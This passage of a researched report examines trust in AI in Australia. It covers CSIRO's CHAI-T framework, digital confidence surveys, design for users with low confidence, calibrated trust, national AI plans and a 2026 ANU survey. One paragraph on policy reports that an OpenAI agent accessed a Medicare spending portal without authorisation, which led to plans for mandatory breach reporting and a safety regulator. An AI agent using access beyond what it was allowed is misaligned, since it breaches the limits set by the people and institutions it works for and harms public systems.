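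Trust scores strongly predicted whether people said they would use the system. In the first two studies, trust and the other variables together explained at least 70 per cent of the variation in these intentions. Some of this predictive power probably comes from overlap between the questions, since someone who has just agreed that they can trust an assistant will tend to say they would follow its recommendation. No one in the studies used a real system, and McGrath and colleagues call for tests against actual behaviour.

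Each participant also rated trust only once, after reading about a system they had never used, but the short version is meant for repeated use by people who know their system well. Researchers still need to show that it can track changes in one person's trust from month to month, and that answering it repeatedly doesn't change how people behave.

### How much evidence supports the framework

CSIRO's *Understanding trust in collaborative human-AI teams* (2022) set out a plan to test the new model "across a range of diverse use cases" in a project due to end in January 2025. The CHAI-T paper says its authors were trying out ways to build trust models for several scientific applications. CSIRO's *Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a book on the wider program, covers trust and radio astronomy. No published study appears to have followed the whole cycle in a working team, although the scale studies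 test a tool that such a study would need.

Other research supports parts of the framework. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, describes simulations with remotely piloted aircraft in which low trust in autonomous agents set off negative feedback loops of the kind CHAI-T predicts and hindered collaboration. The review also notes that research on how trust forms often lacks empirical tests and overlooks how trust adapts as systems change. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) had already identified a need for models specific to particular systems and uses. CHAI-T meets that need but still requires empirical testing.

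The CHAI-T framework's flexibility makes it hard to test. If any of 470 causes might matter in one setting and not in another, almost any result is compatible with the framework as a whole, and researchers can refute only the specific models they build from it. They could usefully compare those models with a much simpler rule, that people trust a system according to how well it has performed lately. Hancock's results make this rule a strong alternative, at least for robots. A CHAI-T model would improve on it only by predicting an operator's trust more accurately, using factors such as how she monitors the software and what happened in the team's first weeks. ASKAP's operations team could supply many episodes but few people, so researchers would need to study several such teams to know whether the result was general.

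The simple rule also leaves out the operator's colleagues. *The evolution of trust research in human-AI teams* cites a 2025 study by Duan and colleagues of trust and distrust "contagion", in which attitudes to an AI teammate spread among the people in a team. A new operator at the telescope may hear that the fault detector is useless before she has seen an alert. According to the social identity approach, she should be more likely to believe this if she already thinks of herself as part of the operations team. Researchers could test this by asking newcomers how strongly they identify with their colleagues, then measuring their trust before and after their first month with the software.

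## What the findings mean for AI design and Australian policy

Bentley and Naughtin end their public article on the 2024 survey by arguing that efforts to make AI inclusive must address people's engagement, aptitude and confidence with technology, as well as their access to it. Otherwise, they say, AI could slow many countries' progress in closing the digital divide, or even widen it.

Bentley and Naughtin don't say how to do this. Most of their examples in the CSIRO article are AI products that directly help people who miss out, such as software that turns a tennis ball's path into sound for blind spectators. A designer of an ordinary system instead needs to know how to make it work for people who doubt they can use it. Bentley and Naughtin do not propose the design steps in the next few paragraphs, which are inferences from the survey and related research.

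### Designing for people with low digital confidence

A state agency might plan to replace the paper form for an energy rebate with a chatbot. If it cared only about access, it would check that the chatbot runs on an old phone and uses little data. To assess aptitude, it would also watch people apply and note where they get stuck. To assess engagement, it would estimate how many eligible people never try the chatbot, since they don't appear in its usage figures. To assess confidence, it would ask applicants how capable they felt before and after using it.

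The agency should also look at the results for confident and unconfident people separately. Suppose 80 per cent of testers finish their application. If two-thirds of the testers are confident and 95 per cent of those finish, only half of the unconfident testers do. An agency that saw only the average might still launch the chatbot. The agency would also need to find some testers offline, for example in libraries or by phone.

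A good first encounter may need a human helper, like the one who sat in on the asthma interviews in Washington. The social identity approach suggests that it matters who the helper is. An older woman who thinks of computers as a young man's subject may learn more from another older woman than from a young technician.

The agency should probably keep the paper form too. Some people avoid AI for good reasons, and if the chatbot is the only way to claim, they will have to rely on it whether they trust it or not.

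### Trust in the people behind the system

Even a confident applicant may want to know who built the chatbot and why. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) argue that trust in AI includes trust in its developers. Both work at CSIRO, where Duenser also worked on CHAI-T.

Duenser and Douglas argue that people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. They are replying to some philosophers who hold that people can only rely on a machine, and cannot trust it, because a machine can't betray anyone. Trust and distrust can also transfer between the supplier and the technology. Most people know little about a particular AI system but have some experience of the organisation that offers it. An applicant who has always had good service at an agency's counter may trust its chatbot before she has any evidence that it works.

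Trust can also rest on rules, which Duenser and Douglas call procedural trust. Someone who dislikes a company, for example, may still trust its product because a regulator inspects it. Published AI ethics principles could encourage this kind of trust, but Duenser and Douglas doubt they will do much without effective governing bodies and penalties for developers who ignore the principles.

They are also sceptical of the common belief that explaining an AI system makes people trust it. Of the 172 papers they reviewed that discuss trust and AI ethics, 108 concerned transparency and explainability, while only 23 concerned accountability and eight concerned contestability, meaning people's ability to challenge a decision. Many of the researchers assumed that transparency or explanations would build trust. Where there was evidence, it was mixed. Explanations sometimes made people more willing to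 trust AI, but transparency sometimes had the opposite effect. Few researchers had checked whether users understood the explanations, or whether the explanations were accurate.

The papers came from a wider review of design patterns for responsible AI, so they may over-represent technical work and miss some psychology experiments. Atf and Lewis's later analysis supplies some of the missing evidence that explainability and trust are correlated, but it doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved. A persuasive explanation of a wrong decision could also raise trust.

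Duenser and Douglas add that transparency may reduce the need for trust. If applicants can see exactly how the agency calculates the rebate, using the chatbot is less risky. If disclosure shows that the calculation is poor, applicants ought to trust the chatbot less, so a fall in trust can be a good result.

Duenser and Douglas recommend that designers tailor explanations to readers' background knowledge. They also want more experiments on which ethical principles affect trust, and for whom. One can infer that the rebate agency could also test whether applicants understand the reasons it gives, tell them which company built the chatbot and which official is responsible for its mistakes, and give them an easy way to challenge a refusal.

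### Confidence without unwarranted trust

Building people's confidence, as Bentley and Naughtin recommend, could lead them to trust AI too much. Many Australians already rely on AI output without checking it, and a course could make people feel more confident without making them more skilled.

The aim should be calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is. Confidence in one's own ability with technology is different from trust in a particular system, and it may make people more willing to question an answer or check it elsewhere. Whether a course that builds confidence has this effect presumably depends on what it teaches, so evaluators should measure more than confidence. They could show learners 20 answers from an AI tool, ten right and ten wrong, and record whether learners accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

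| Invented example | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| After a course that only builds confidence | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| After a course that also teaches checking | 8 | 2 | 16 |

A course that raises only people's confidence leaves them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though it would look successful in a survey of confidence or AI use.

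Real tools are often right much more than half the time, which complicates the comparison. If 90 answers in every 100 were right, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, the confidence-only course would raise good decisions from 44 to 84 in every 100. The course that teaches checking would raise them only to 80, but people who took it would accept two wrong answers in every 100, compared with seven for the confidence-only group. Those five extra mistakes would matter little for recipes but a great deal for doses of medicine. A good course would therefore also teach people which tasks need checking.

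One Australian programme shows why this is worth measuring. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), people who took AI training through the technology organisation Infoxchange gained an average of 70 per cent in confidence but only 30 per cent in skills. The figures may come from scales that aren't comparable, but if the objection is right, confidence should grow faster than skill, as it appears to have done here.

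### Australian policy in late 2026

The federal government published the National AI Plan in December 2025 to capture the opportunities of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. Spreading the benefits is the goal closest to Bentley's concerns. The government notes that about one in five Australians, and around 40 per cent of First Nations people, remain digitally excluded, and that digital divides make it harder to adopt AI.

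Some measures in the plan go beyond access. Alongside better broadband, the government lists a network of digital mentors for First Nations people. It also describes Digital Sisters: AI for Good, which the charity Good Things Australia runs with Telstra, Microsoft and LinkedIn. The programme will have ten community and virtual hubs, where mentors help people become confident with AI in everyday life.

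The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says it will judge progress by monitoring adoption, skills and responsible AI practices. That list leaves out people's confidence and whether their trust is warranted. Adoption could rise while the least confident people fall further behind. The government also presents trust mainly as a requirement for adoption, arguing that Australia can't seize AI's economic opportunities without trust. A policy of calibrated trust would also have to accept that people should trust some systems less.

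There is no documentary evidence that Bentley's work on digital confidence influenced the plan. The plan's reference list includes one report she co-wrote, *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Bratanova, Hajkowicz and colleagues, 2025), on which she is fifth of seven authors. That report maps companies, patents, research and jobs, and the government uses it for figures such as the number of Australian AI companies. The government's source on digital exclusion is the Australian Digital Inclusion Index. No Australian policy document appears to cite the 2024 survey. The plan and the survey cover similar issues, but researchers and charities were working on digital inclusion long before either.

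A separate plan, the Australian Government's *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service* (2025), covers the government's own use of AI but not personal or industry use. Every public servant will get basic training, clear guidance and access to generative AI tools. Each agency must appoint a Chief AI Officer and track and report its AI use. The plan may therefore build the confidence of the rebate agency's staff, but it does little directly for applicants.

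Katy Gallagher, the finance minister, said that in this plan, trust includes knowing what AI can and can't do for government and telling people when officials use it. This idea of trust is fairly close to calibration. But part of a Chief AI Officer's job is to promote adoption, and figures on AI use won't show whether staff trust the tools too much. An agency could find out by planting known errors in practice tasks and counting how many its staff catch.

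CSIRO says its role is to help organisations build and adopt AI responsibly. In *How CSIRO is guiding Australia's responsible AI adoption*, CSIRO (2025) emphasises human oversight and people's ability to check AI output and question decisions that affect them. It is working with the Audit Office of New South Wales on how auditors can supervise AI systems. CSIRO and the National AI Centre, a government body that supports industry, have also written guidance on adopting AI and labelling AI-generated content. CSIRO expects clear labelling to support trust, the kind of claim Duenser and Douglas want researchers to test.

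Other CSIRO research supports their view that the people behind a technology matter. Justine Lacey, a co-author of CHAI-T, led national surveys in 2021, 2022 and 2024 on trust in organisations that do science and technology research. Her team found four drivers of trust (Adams, 2025): governance, research ethics and integrity, risk management, and scientists' responsiveness to society, which was the strongest. People trusted these organisations more if they believed scientists think through the consequences of their work and might change it in response to the public. Most respondents disagreed that science and technology are reducing inequality. The surveys weren't specifically about AI companies, so the drivers may rank differently for those companies.

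In the National AI Plan, the government chose to rely mostly on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to test systems and advise on risks. It changed course in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had accessed a Medicare spending portal without authorisation in June. The government now intends to make companies report AI breaches (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also announced a regulator to enforce legal standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia (Deccan Chronicle, *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal*, 2026). A rapid review then made 18 recommendations, including a duty to report misaligned AI behaviour (EconoTimes, *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access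 Incident*, 2026).

These are still plans. If the regulator gets real powers, it could provide some of the enforcement that Duenser and Douglas consider necessary for procedural trust, but it wouldn't make the rebate chatbot easier to use for someone who feels they're no good with computers.

### The 2026 ANU survey

*AI Adoption in Australia* (Herrington, Biddle and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Australian National University (ANU) in partnership with Google, provides the most detailed recent evidence on what Australians want from AI policy. The researchers surveyed 3,577 adults in October 2025 and interviewed 15 senior people in organisations that adopted AI early. The results, which ANU announced in July 2026, show that 48.6 per cent of Australian adults had used generative AI. The researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population, but they drew respondents from a consumer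 panel, which probably included few people who are offline.

Some of the results fit the spill-over argument. People's interest in emerging technology strongly predicted how positive they felt about generative AI. Women felt less positive than men, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for interest in technology. But the question about interest named generative AI as an example, which explains some of the link between interest and positive feelings. Women were also about as likely as men to have used generative AI, which is another sign that people's attitudes to it don't always match their use of it.

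When asked what limited their use, 65.8 per cent of respondents agreed that they worried about their personal data and 57 per cent that they lacked training or skills. Women and older people were the most likely to agree with each. Training could help with the lack of skills, but it would not improve how companies handle data. Only 43.3 per cent trusted technology companies to develop or manage generative AI responsibly, compared with 55.8 per cent for the Australian government and 68.4 per cent for universities and research institutions.

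The survey included an experiment relevant to trust in people. Each respondent read about a professional, such as a doctor or a journalist, who had used AI to write part of a document, and the researchers randomly varied details of the story. Respondents found the use of AI less acceptable when the writer was a stranger than when they were told to imagine someone they had known for years, and less acceptable when AI had written more of the document. Across all versions, 77.3 per cent wanted the document labelled and 61.4 per cent wanted the government to regulate this kind of use.

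Herrington and colleagues make six policy proposals:

- invest in AI skills and digital inclusion across all regions
- develop standards and education for trustworthy AI
- help each sector adapt existing AI models to Australian needs
- build First Nations data sovereignty and cultural values into AI governance
- recognise that confidence depends on identity, narratives and trust as well as infrastructure
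- make Australia a leader in sustainable AI based on its own values.

The proposal about confidence is close to Bentley's position, though the report's reference list doesn't include her work. It is the vaguest proposal about what a government should do. The evidence for it comes largely from the 15 interviews, which can't show how common such feelings are in the population.

Google's involvement deserves some weight, because the company sells generative AI and would gain from several of these proposals, especially wider training. But the report also contains findings that are awkward for the industry, including low trust in technology companies and the view of 66.2 per cent of Australians that governing generative AI is the government's responsibility.
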